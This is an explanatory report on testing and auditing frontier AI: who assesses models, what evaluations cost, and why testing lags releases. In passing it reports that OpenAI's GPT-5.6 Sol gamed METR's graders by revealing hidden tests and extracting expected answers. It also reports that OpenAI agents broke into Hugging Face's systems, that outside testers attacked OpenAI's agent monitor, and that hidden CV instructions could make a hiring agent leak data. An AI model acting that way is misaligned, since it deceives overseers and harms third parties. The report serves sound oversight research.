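# Can testing and independent inspection keep pace with AI systems, and who should pay for the audits?

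## What are testing and auditing, and who does them?

AI auditing means examining an AI system, or the company behind it, to establish whether the system is safe and does what its maker claims. The term comes from accounting, and much of the method comes from software testing and computer security. Auditors examine systems ranging from general models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to narrow products, such as software that ranks job applicants.

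The scale of AI use makes testing hard. A model may have millions of users, and its company keeps adjusting it after release, while far fewer people try to find out what it can do and how it goes wrong. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and it limits how many requests they can send.

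### Evaluation, verification and audit

People often use "verification", "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. Verification means confirming whether one specific claim, commitment or property is true, for instance that a training run used as much computing power as the developer stated. The paper defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it, though most people in the field use the word more narrowly, for tests of what a system can do or how it behaves. An audit is larger and more formal. A qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then gives assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards.

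OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from June 2026, can illustrate evaluation, verification and auditing. In an evaluation before its release, the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) gave the model a collection of software tasks and tried to estimate how long a task it could manage. OpenAI also gave METR written answers about key claims that bear on risk, and checking one of those answers against OpenAI's internal records would be verification. An auditor would look more broadly at how OpenAI trained, secured, tested and released the model, what its staff say in interviews, and whether all this matches the company's published safety policy and the law. The auditor would then report a conclusion for other people to rely on.

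The usefulness of verification depends on the claim being checked. Brundage and colleagues imagine a company that says only "we thought about safety before deploying this system". Confirming that would tell the public almost nothing, so they want auditors to check companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own statements.

A substantial claim can also lack support. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR read the argument alongside material that Anthropic had not published. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was judging the argument, so the risk may still be low.

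Evaluation without verification leaves a different gap, because the version outsiders test may differ from the version the public gets. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release but could not run the tests it needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that everyone else then had only OpenAI's word that the finished product was safe.

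### Auditing a model, a product or a company

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, which the vendor built on a general model from a frontier developer, a company whose models are among the most capable available. One assessor might test the model alone by giving it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Another might test the product, with the vendor's instructions and the employer's settings in place, to see which applicants it passes over. A third might examine the vendor to find out who decides whether a skewed result needs fixing, whether customers are told about it, and whether anyone retests after an update. Passing one of these assessments does not guarantee passing the others.

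Product audits matter because, as EqualAI head Miriam Vogel told Axios, people mostly encounter AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other companies that deploy systems without building them. Brundage and colleagues leave such companies out of their proposal but see product audits and model audits as dependent on each other. They think an audit of the hiring vendor would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. A model audit cannot show how the model behaves in a particular high-risk setting, so someone still has to check the setting.

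For frontier developers, the same paper argues for examining the whole company. It uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of testing one component in isolation and treating the result as a finding about overall risk. A model can do harm without being released to the public, for example when its developer uses it internally or when someone steals it because security was poor. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, goes further, arguing that public release is no longer the important barrier, since a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its makers did not intend) could cause harm during training or internal testing. Some recent work already examines the company itself. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks in 2026 attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its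 internal agents, and found several new weaknesses.

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) had already looked beyond the model, listing five kinds of audit that cover the AI system's behaviour, the design of its training, the plan for deploying it, security, and governance. The field still lacks detailed agreement on what a company must do to pass. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors, as an early "bronze standard" and called for a more demanding one. Until such standards exist, a company-wide audit depends heavily on the auditor's judgement, and it costs more than a set of model tests.

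### Who does the work

Assessments fall into three types according to the assessor's relation to the developer. A first-party assessment is done by the developer itself. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a stake in the transaction, typically a customer, such as a bank that tries out a vendor's hiring software before signing the contract. Some writers on algorithmic audits instead use "second-party" for assessments by a contractor the developer hires. A third-party assessment is done by a body independent of both sides of the transaction. Here, "outside assessor" means any organisation, separate from the developer, that evaluates or audits its systems.

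Developers' own teams have the easiest access to a model, and their tests feed directly into decisions about its release. Anthropic wrote in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. Anthropic distinguishes these safety tests from capability tests, which show whether a model can do something, such as find a flaw in a program. Safety tests measure how readily a model causes or contributes to harm, and how severe that harm would be.

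The argument for adding outsiders is partly about incentives. The company that judges whether a model is too risky to sell also wants to sell it, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Apollo Research argued in 2023 that even in a well-meaning company, internal auditors may go easy on colleagues because they do not want to slow them down. Outsiders who work with several developers can also carry lessons from one to another. But outsiders usually see less than insiders do, and a favourable opinion from someone who saw little can create false confidence.

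Several research organisations, most of them non-profits, do this work. METR is the best known. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. METR did twelve in partnership with the developer and three, all of Chinese models, without any company's involvement. Nine date from 2025 and only two from 2026, when METR spent more of its effort reviewing companies' risk reports and internal monitoring. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Transluce builds tools for studying how AI systems behave.

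Governments have their own testing institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Brundage and colleagues credit both institutes with finding safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. Government and private testers sometimes examine the same model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), AISI and Apollo Research each tested an early version of an Anthropic model, and outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings to compare with its own.

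The rest are commercial firms. Gray Swan, a security company, writes its own tests, runs them on new releases and publishes the results; its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* held reports on 78 models by November 2026. EquiStamp builds evaluations for clients. Large accounting firms and product-testing laboratories have the longest experience of auditing in general, and Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, expects some of them to move into frontier AI.

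The independence of these bodies is a matter of degree. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

METR has been careful about the word "audit". In May 2024 Beth Barnes, then its head of research, wrote that METR had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots. METR had no right to disclose what it found, nobody had formally agreed that the findings would influence release, and the testers never had the final version of GPT-4. Its work has grown since then, and METR now describes it as "evaluations, incident investigations,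 and other published assessments" rather than as audits.

The main advocate of full audits is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage launched in January 2026. He had worked at OpenAI for seven years, advising on policy and on preparing for human-level AI, before leaving in October 2024. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that AVERI wanted to promote audits and develop standards for them, but was not interested in conducting them itself. "We're a think tank," Brundage told him. AVERI does run pilots, however. In August 2026 it took part in one that counts as an evaluation under the definitions above. Google DeepMind (2026) called it the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model, meaning that Google could not see the test questions and AVERI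 could not see the model's inner workings. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, and that the public never saw a score.

### Four ways to fall behind

Whether all these people can keep pace with AI is really four questions, and the answers may differ.

An audit describes a system at a particular time, but developers keep releasing changes to the model and the software around it, and users find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks". They would attach conditions to each finding so that it lapses when the system changes in a way that matters.

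Models also grow more capable, and a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing them, stops separating strong models from weak ones when they all score near the top. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios of "a crisis in benchmarking". Harder tests need scarcer materials. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that a client wanted a cybersecurity benchmark based on serious unpublished flaws, and that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the market where hackers and governments buy them. METR's test also reached its limits when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that it completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that METR got 11.3 hours when it counted the model's apparent cheating as failure. When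 it counted the same attempts as successes, the figure passed 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR trusts its own test.

The volume of AI activity has also grown with the spread of agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. A chatbot's answer may take a minute to read, but an agent repairing a large program may open hundreds of files and run many commands. Its transcript, the record of what it read, wrote, reasoned and did during one run, can be as long as a book. Companies measure and charge for this text in tokens, chunks that are on average a little shorter than an English word. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For that incident alone, three outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked from roughly 1,300 transcripts.

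The number of test runs also limits what a test can prove about rare behaviour. If an assessor watches 1,000 independent runs and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% level of confidence. In general, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs. At a rate of 3 in 1,000, a system that performs a million runs a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that the test runs resemble real use.

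The last question is whether auditors have enough money and skilled people. When AVERI launched, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. METR, a larger body funded by donations, announced about $71 million in new commitments in August 2026. Better methods can make this money go further. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), published by AISI, found that about ten questions were enough for each of several safety benchmarks when each question was chosen based on earlier answers. This cut the cost of running those benchmarks by 97 to 99%. It is harder to economise on people. Auditing AI takes both technical skill and knowledge of governance, and Kahn notes that people who have both often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. Brundage suggests mixed teams, with members from an audit firm,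 a cybersecurity company and a safety non-profit, and perhaps an academic.

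## What does it cost to test an AI system?

The cost of testing an AI system depends on the system and on what the assessor wants to establish. Running a cheap model through a short benchmark can cost less than a dollar. Running a strong agent once through long tasks can cost thousands of dollars, and showing that a failure is extremely rare can cost several million.

Testers spend money on using the model, grading its work, repeating runs, building the tasks and paying experts. Most published figures cover only using the model, because companies charge for it by the token and software can log every charge. Human work is usually reported in hours or weeks, if at all.

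### Using the model

The most detailed public accounts of testing costs come from a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, using nine benchmarks that covered coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. They made 21,730 runs, each a single attempt by one agent at one task, and spent about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per run. The agents used 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly 115,000 per run.

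Individual bills varied widely around that average. In September 2025 Anthropic charged $15 for every million tokens that Claude Opus 4.1 read and $75 for every million it wrote, while Google charged 10 cents and 40 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Costs also depended on the benchmark. Evaluating one agent cost $13 on average on ScienceAgentBench, where agents analyse data, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, where they carry out tasks on websites. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, so the leaderboard has no result for that combination.

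The scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control software that turn a model into an agent, also affects the cost of testing. On the Online Mind2Web benchmark, testing Claude Sonnet 4 in one scaffold cost $1,577, while GPT-5 in another cost $171 and scored two percentage points higher. That comparison changed both the model and the scaffold, so it doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a more direct comparison by Exgentic, a project that compares agent configurations, which spent $22,000 and found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks, with the scaffold as a major cause. A researcher comparing models can choose a cheaper scaffold, but someone auditing a hiring agent has to test the one employers use.

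GAIA is a benchmark of 165 questions that call for web search and reasoning. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) analysed the leaderboard's records and found that one pass through GAIA cost $140 at the median and $2,829 at most, before any discount for text that the model had already processed. Higher spending did not reliably produce better results. According to Hugging Face, an agent that cost $2,828 to run got 28.5% of the questions right, while another got 57.6% right for $1,686.

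Some tests also need rented hardware. In OpenAI's MLE-Bench, an agent enters 75 machine learning competitions and has 24 hours on a graphics processor for each, so one pass takes 1,800 processor hours. Hugging Face prices those hours at $2,700 and the whole pass, including model use, at roughly $5,500.

### Building tasks, grading and expert labour

Long tasks take a lot of human work to prepare. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code. For each paper, the team spent several weeks writing a marking scheme with one of the paper's authors. Together, the schemes contain 8,316 small requirements, each of which a submission either meets or does not.

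Grading was the next problem, because an expert needed tens of hours to mark a single attempt. Marking all 20 papers for one agent would take hundreds of hours. The team built an AI grader that did the job for about $66 an attempt and got an F1 score of 0.83 when compared with human experts. F1 combines the share of requirements the grader passed that deserved to pass with the share of deserving requirements that it caught, and a perfect grader would score 1. Using a stronger model, o1, as the grader raised the score only to 0.84, at a cost that Hugging Face puts at about $830 an attempt.

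Hugging Face estimates that one PaperBench evaluation costs about $9,500, including $8,000 for the agent's model use and $1,320 for AI grading. That total excludes the weeks of work on marking schemes, which OpenAI has already paid for. Anyone who wants a comparable test of another ability would have to pay for new marking schemes.

People are also needed to provide scores to compare with an AI system's. Starace and colleagues recruited machine learning PhDs to attempt three of the papers. After 48 hours, the best of three human attempts at each paper averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1. Nine 48-hour attempts would take 432 hours of expert time. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, that is $43,200, slightly more than the cost of the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard. METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks, used 71 attempts by human experts of up to eight hours each, or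 up to 568 hours in total.

Human comparisons are cheap when the tasks are short and get more expensive as agents take on longer work. Investigations after something has gone wrong, such as the six-day inquiry at OpenAI, also get more expensive, because skilled people's time is a large part of the cost.

Setting up a test also takes labour. Kapoor and colleagues say that getting one existing benchmark to run could take a person-week before they built shared software for it. They also wasted the money they spent on a set of customer service runs, because they had to throw out the results after discovering that the scaffold contained examples from the benchmark itself.

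### What a single try misses

Most benchmark scores come from one try at each task, which makes it hard to distinguish a model that always succeeds from one that usually does. To measure the difference, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google wrote 544 short questions for *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). Many are about pictures; one, for example, asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants that require the same skill.

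The team ran 18 models six times on every question. The questions came in families of four, and the team used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 tries right if it tried each question in a family four times. The five best models got 96 to 98% of single tries right, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 had to be right.

| Model | Single try | All 16 tries at a family |
|---|---|---|
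| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29 points behind when every try had to succeed. The second gap should matter more to an employer who wants software to treat a thousand similar applications consistently.

The failure rates do not show how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from a small panel had got wrong. The questions also take some effort for people. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the final set of original questions right.

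The results also show that repeating questions is a better use of a testing budget for some models than for others. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being right on every try, it would answer the same question correctly 16 times in a row only about 70% of the time, since 0.978 to the power of 16 is 0.70. It did so 92.4% of the time, because its failures were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Asking it the same questions again adds little, so an assessor would learn more by writing new ones. GPT-6 Luna was more erratic. It got 74.8% of single tries right but only 60.9% of questions right four times out of four, so repeats are worth paying for with this model.

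Repeating tests on agents quickly becomes expensive. Hugging Face calculates that running each task eight times would raise the cost of the leaderboard from $40,000 to $320,000, and the cost of a single PaperBench evaluation to more than $75,000. Repeated runs can also change the result substantially. On τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, success fell from 60% on one run to 25% when an agent had to succeed on all eight.

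### The price of ruling out a rare failure

Eight repeats are far too few to detect failures that happen once in thousands of runs. An assessor can use the 3/n rule from the previous section to work out how many runs are needed. The rule is based on how likely it is that a test would show no failures if the system actually failed more often than the results suggest.

Suppose the system fails with probability p on each run. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor can reject any value of p that would make the streak less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

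(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

By this rule, ruling out a failure rate above r takes about 3/r runs without a failure. The table below shows what those runs would cost at the leaderboard's average of $1.84 each and at $17.14 each, the highest cost per task that Ndzomga found on GAIA.

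| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at $1.84 a run | Cost at $17.14 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 300 | $550 | $5,100 |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $5,500 | $51,000 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $55,000 | $514,000 |
| Above 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $5.5 million | $51 million |

Even at the rate in the bottom row, a system that performs a million runs a day would still fail about once a day.

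These sums assume that the test runs resemble real use, that the system stays the same throughout, and that the grader detects every failure. If the grader misses half of the failures, the assessor needs twice as many runs. The prices also assume that no run fails. One failure among the n runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Thirty thousand runs spread over 100 prompts provide much less evidence than the same number of runs on different prompts. In one family of spatial questions in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed runs, while the other three variants together accounted for 11. An assessor who used only those three could have run them thousands of times and still missed most of the problem.

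Assessors can find failures much more cheaply if they have some idea of where a system might fail and test there. For example, an agent that screens job applications might leak another applicant's data on one in every 100 CVs that contain hidden instructions. If one CV in 10,000 contains such instructions, the leak happens once in a million ordinary runs, and an assessor who sampled ordinary CVs would need about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. An assessor who suspected hidden instructions and tested only CVs that contain them would need 300 runs for the same chance, at a cost of about $550.

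If none of those 300 runs leaks data, the assessor can say that the agent leaks data on fewer than about one in 100 CVs of that sort, but has learned nothing about failures with other causes. Targeted search is therefore a poor way to prove that a system is safe, though it works well for proving that a problem exists. It also shifts spending from running the model to paying people to work out what could go wrong.

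### Fewer tasks

Assessors can also save money by using fewer tasks. This has worked well for older benchmarks, in which a model answers each question once and uses no tools. In 2022 Stanford researchers tested 30 models on HELM, a collection of 42 sets of questions and other language tasks, for about $100,000 in total. Hugging Face describes later work that used 100 to 200 times less computing and still put the models in nearly the same order. Another team cut MMLU, a general knowledge exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. AISI's ten-question safety tests, described in the previous section, use similar statistics.

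Such large cuts are possible because most questions barely distinguish one model from another. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't show which is better. In the standard statistical model of exams, the information from a question is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the test-taker answers correctly. This is highest at p = 0.5 and close to zero for very easy or very hard questions. Results on different questions also tend to be correlated, so a hundred well-chosen questions can replace thousands.

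Ndzomga tried the same approach on agents, using results from eight benchmarks. The method keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. On the seven benchmarks with enough such tasks, it removed 44 to 70% of the tasks, which cuts the cost of a test by roughly half to two-thirds. Reducing SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of software repairs, from 50 tasks to 21 saved about $95 on a typical bill of $163.

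The saving is smaller partly because agent benchmarks are short to begin with. Those in Ndzomga's study had between 45 and 307 tasks, and each task involves a whole run with many calls to the model. Success on one task is also a weak predictor of success on another, with average correlations between tasks ranging from 0.03 to 0.30. A new scaffold can also change which tasks an agent can solve, so tasks selected based on older agents may give an inaccurate score for a newer one.

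The shorter tests preserved rankings much better than scores. When Ndzomga predicted results for agents built on an unfamiliar scaffold, the best selection methods still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. But the shorter test accounted for 65% of the variation in scores, down from 90% when the examples included agents with the same scaffold.

That is good enough for a company deciding which of two agents to buy, but it is a serious weakness for a safety assessor, who needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all, regardless of its rank. Ndzomga advises against the method when absolute capability matters. The method also discards the tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, where a new dangerous ability would probably appear first.

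Sharing results would save money without shortening the test. Hugging Face points out that a developer, a university group and an auditor may each pay for nearly the same runs, because most teams publish only a final score. If teams published full records of their runs, the next team could spend its budget on something new. Test tasks are harder to share, because developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private.

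### Limits on each run

Testers can save money by stopping each run after a fixed number of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that such limits make agents look weaker than they are. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's collection of short cybersecurity tasks were solved only when agents could use at least 10 million tokens, and some took as many as 50 million. A longer AISI exercise, The Last Ones, simulates an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

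The supporting experiments also covered other fields. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with five runs per task in each of two set-ups. They allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens a run, which is ten to a thousand times more than usual. When an agent's working memory filled up, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the agent could continue. Agents could submit answers repeatedly, but they found out whether each answer was correct in only one of the set-ups.

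According to AISI, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Raising it to 5 million improved performance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, by about 22%. But on HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit.

With a low fixed token limit, agents get a full attempt at short tasks but run out of tokens on the longest ones. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would need for the task. A one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions.

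The token limit has a large effect on time horizons. AISI measures the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the 50% METR uses. For the best models on cybersecurity tasks, the estimate was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the previous year, the measured trend of improvement was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

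For cybersecurity, the higher figures are the better guide to risk, despite the fair objection that nobody in real work tells an agent at once whether its answer is right. AISI accepts that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own progress, and hacking is one of those areas because an intruder can see whether a break-in has worked. A well-funded attacker also would not stop at a tester's limit.

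Longer runs are also much more expensive. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens for text read by Claude Opus 4.1. At that price, a run of 2.5 million tokens costs $37.50 and a run of 50 million costs $750, before any discount and assuming the model only reads text. The limits set by McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 27 billion tokens for one model in one set-up, about 11 times what the entire Holistic Agent Leaderboard used. Actual use was lower because many runs ended early. AISI is now looking for the smallest budget that still gives accurate results, and for ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

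### Prices are falling, but assessors have to pay early

AI itself is quickly getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

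At that rate, a set of results that cost $40,000 would cost about $3,100 a year later. This helps anyone who repeats the same test on a product after each update, provided the product itself moves to cheaper models. It helps much less with frontier models, because assessors want to test the newest ones on the hardest tasks they can manage. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that a fixed level of capability gets much cheaper over time, while frontier performance keeps requiring more spending.

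The tasks are also getting longer. AISI estimated, using its low token limit, that time horizons in cybersecurity were doubling every 4.7 months. If that continues, the longest tasks a model can complete would become nearly six times longer in a year, and the tokens needed to test them would rise three- to sixfold. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure may not apply to long agent tasks, because its five benchmarks contain none.

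Ben Cottier argued in a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, that waiting for prices to fall would defeat the purpose of many safety tests (Cottier, 2025). A model often does better when its user spends more on running it. By spending heavily on a test today, an assessor can find out what ordinary users will be able to do soon, when the same ability becomes cheap.

Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a new level, at a rate of about 75-fold a year. If that rate held for a year, a cyberattack that an agent can now carry out for $1,000 in model use would cost about $13. An assessor who waited the year would save nearly 99% of the cost of the test, but would discover the danger only when almost anyone could afford the attack. In May 2025, Cottier gave a rough estimate that thorough and timely testing might cost millions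 of dollars a year. AISI's results since then suggest that the most informative tests need much larger token budgets than most evaluators allow.

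## Can testing keep up with how fast systems change?

Outside assessors can usually run a set of standard tests on a new model before its release. A deeper assessment can take months, during which the developer may release several newer models.

### Testing windows and release gaps

Anthropic released new versions of its Opus model on 16 April, 28 May, 24 July and 22 September 2026 (Maier, 2026, *Both Columns, One Vendor*), so the gaps between releases were 42, 57 and 60 days. METR (2026) had access to the last of these, Claude Opus 5.5, for ten business days, or two calendar weeks, before its release. It had also had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, from another Anthropic line, and had published that evaluation only three weeks earlier.

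METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that measuring a model's time horizon, one of METR's standard measurements, takes one to two weeks or more. Staff first connect the model to its tools and adjust the set-up on a few practice tasks. They then run every task six times, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory the runs finish in a day, but software breaks and some tasks need repair. Afterwards, several people review the runs in which the agent may have cheated. Faster models would do little to shorten the repairs or the review.

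METR tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It wanted to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's own AI research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not check whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds or whether the model had aims its makers never intended. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic judged it "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers" and described the outside testing as consistent with that.

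The second question is about the company, which testers can learn little about from ten days of using a model. METR spent months on a fuller answer, using internal data and staff interviews, and published it on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

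In September, Anthropic had written that its measures did not show a sustained doubling caused by AI. Both findings can be true, because if progress doubled and AI caused 60% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.6 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. But the public got METR's estimate six weeks after Opus 5.5 went on sale.

Another METR report took even longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. By the time it was published, Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models it reviewed was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

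METR's summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation does not give the length of the testing period. OpenAI let METR use the final model, read its unedited reasoning and try a "railfree" version, whose name suggests that OpenAI had removed some safeguards, but METR still could not produce a time horizon it trusted. In addition to the estimates of 11.3 hours and over 270 hours described earlier, METR calculated an estimate that excluded every run with cheating, which was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

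METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. METR based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. According to R&D World, OpenAI began giving the model to selected partners on 26 June, the day METR's summary came out.

The trend had also supported METR's conclusion about Claude Mythos 5 earlier that month. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The results were consistent with "roughly on-trend" progress, and METR thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to make a more confident assessment.

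Evaluators can sensibly save time by relying on a trend. After a fuller study of GPT-5, METR judged that small improvements on similar models were unlikely to be dangerous. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max arrived, it therefore mainly had to check that the model was such an improvement. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. This method works only if the measurement can reveal a model far above the trend, and METR no longer had such a measurement for Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

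Complaints about short testing periods go back at least to April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut some testing from months to days. Access before release still ranges from none to more than 20 business days.

### How tests wear out

More time would not help much if the tests no longer worked. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of AI programming, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the project's code and writes a fix, which a grading program checks with tests the model has not seen. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the grading tests that OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions.

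Benchmarks also become less informative through saturation, when all the leading models score near the top. By the formula in the previous section, a question that a model gets right 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much information as one it gets right half the time.

Leaked questions are harder to detect. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public websites that also show the original programmers' fixes. Training data collected after those fixes were posted may include both, so a high score could reflect memory as well as skill.

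Faulty grading can make good models look worse than they are. A grading test might require a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's problems have tests like this, which a model could pass only by knowing the original fix. A model that hadn't seen the fixes could then score at most 90%, and one that scored 95% would probably have memorised some of the answers. Near the top of such a benchmark, a higher score may be evidence of leaked questions.

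Graders can also pass work that should fail. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR was going to use. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's staff had to find such cases in long records and decide how to count them.

Assessors can use tasks with no maximum score instead of paying for new, private questions to replace a worn-out benchmark. The competition METR used for Opus 5.5 has no maximum score because a model can always try to finish training sooner. METR (2026) had a narrow basis for its view that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, because it relied largely on this one task and on information from Anthropic.

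### Does METR's measure of task length still work?

METR's time horizon was meant to last longer than an ordinary benchmark, because it has no top score. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for each task, then fits a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success. A simple version of the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time for a task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success.

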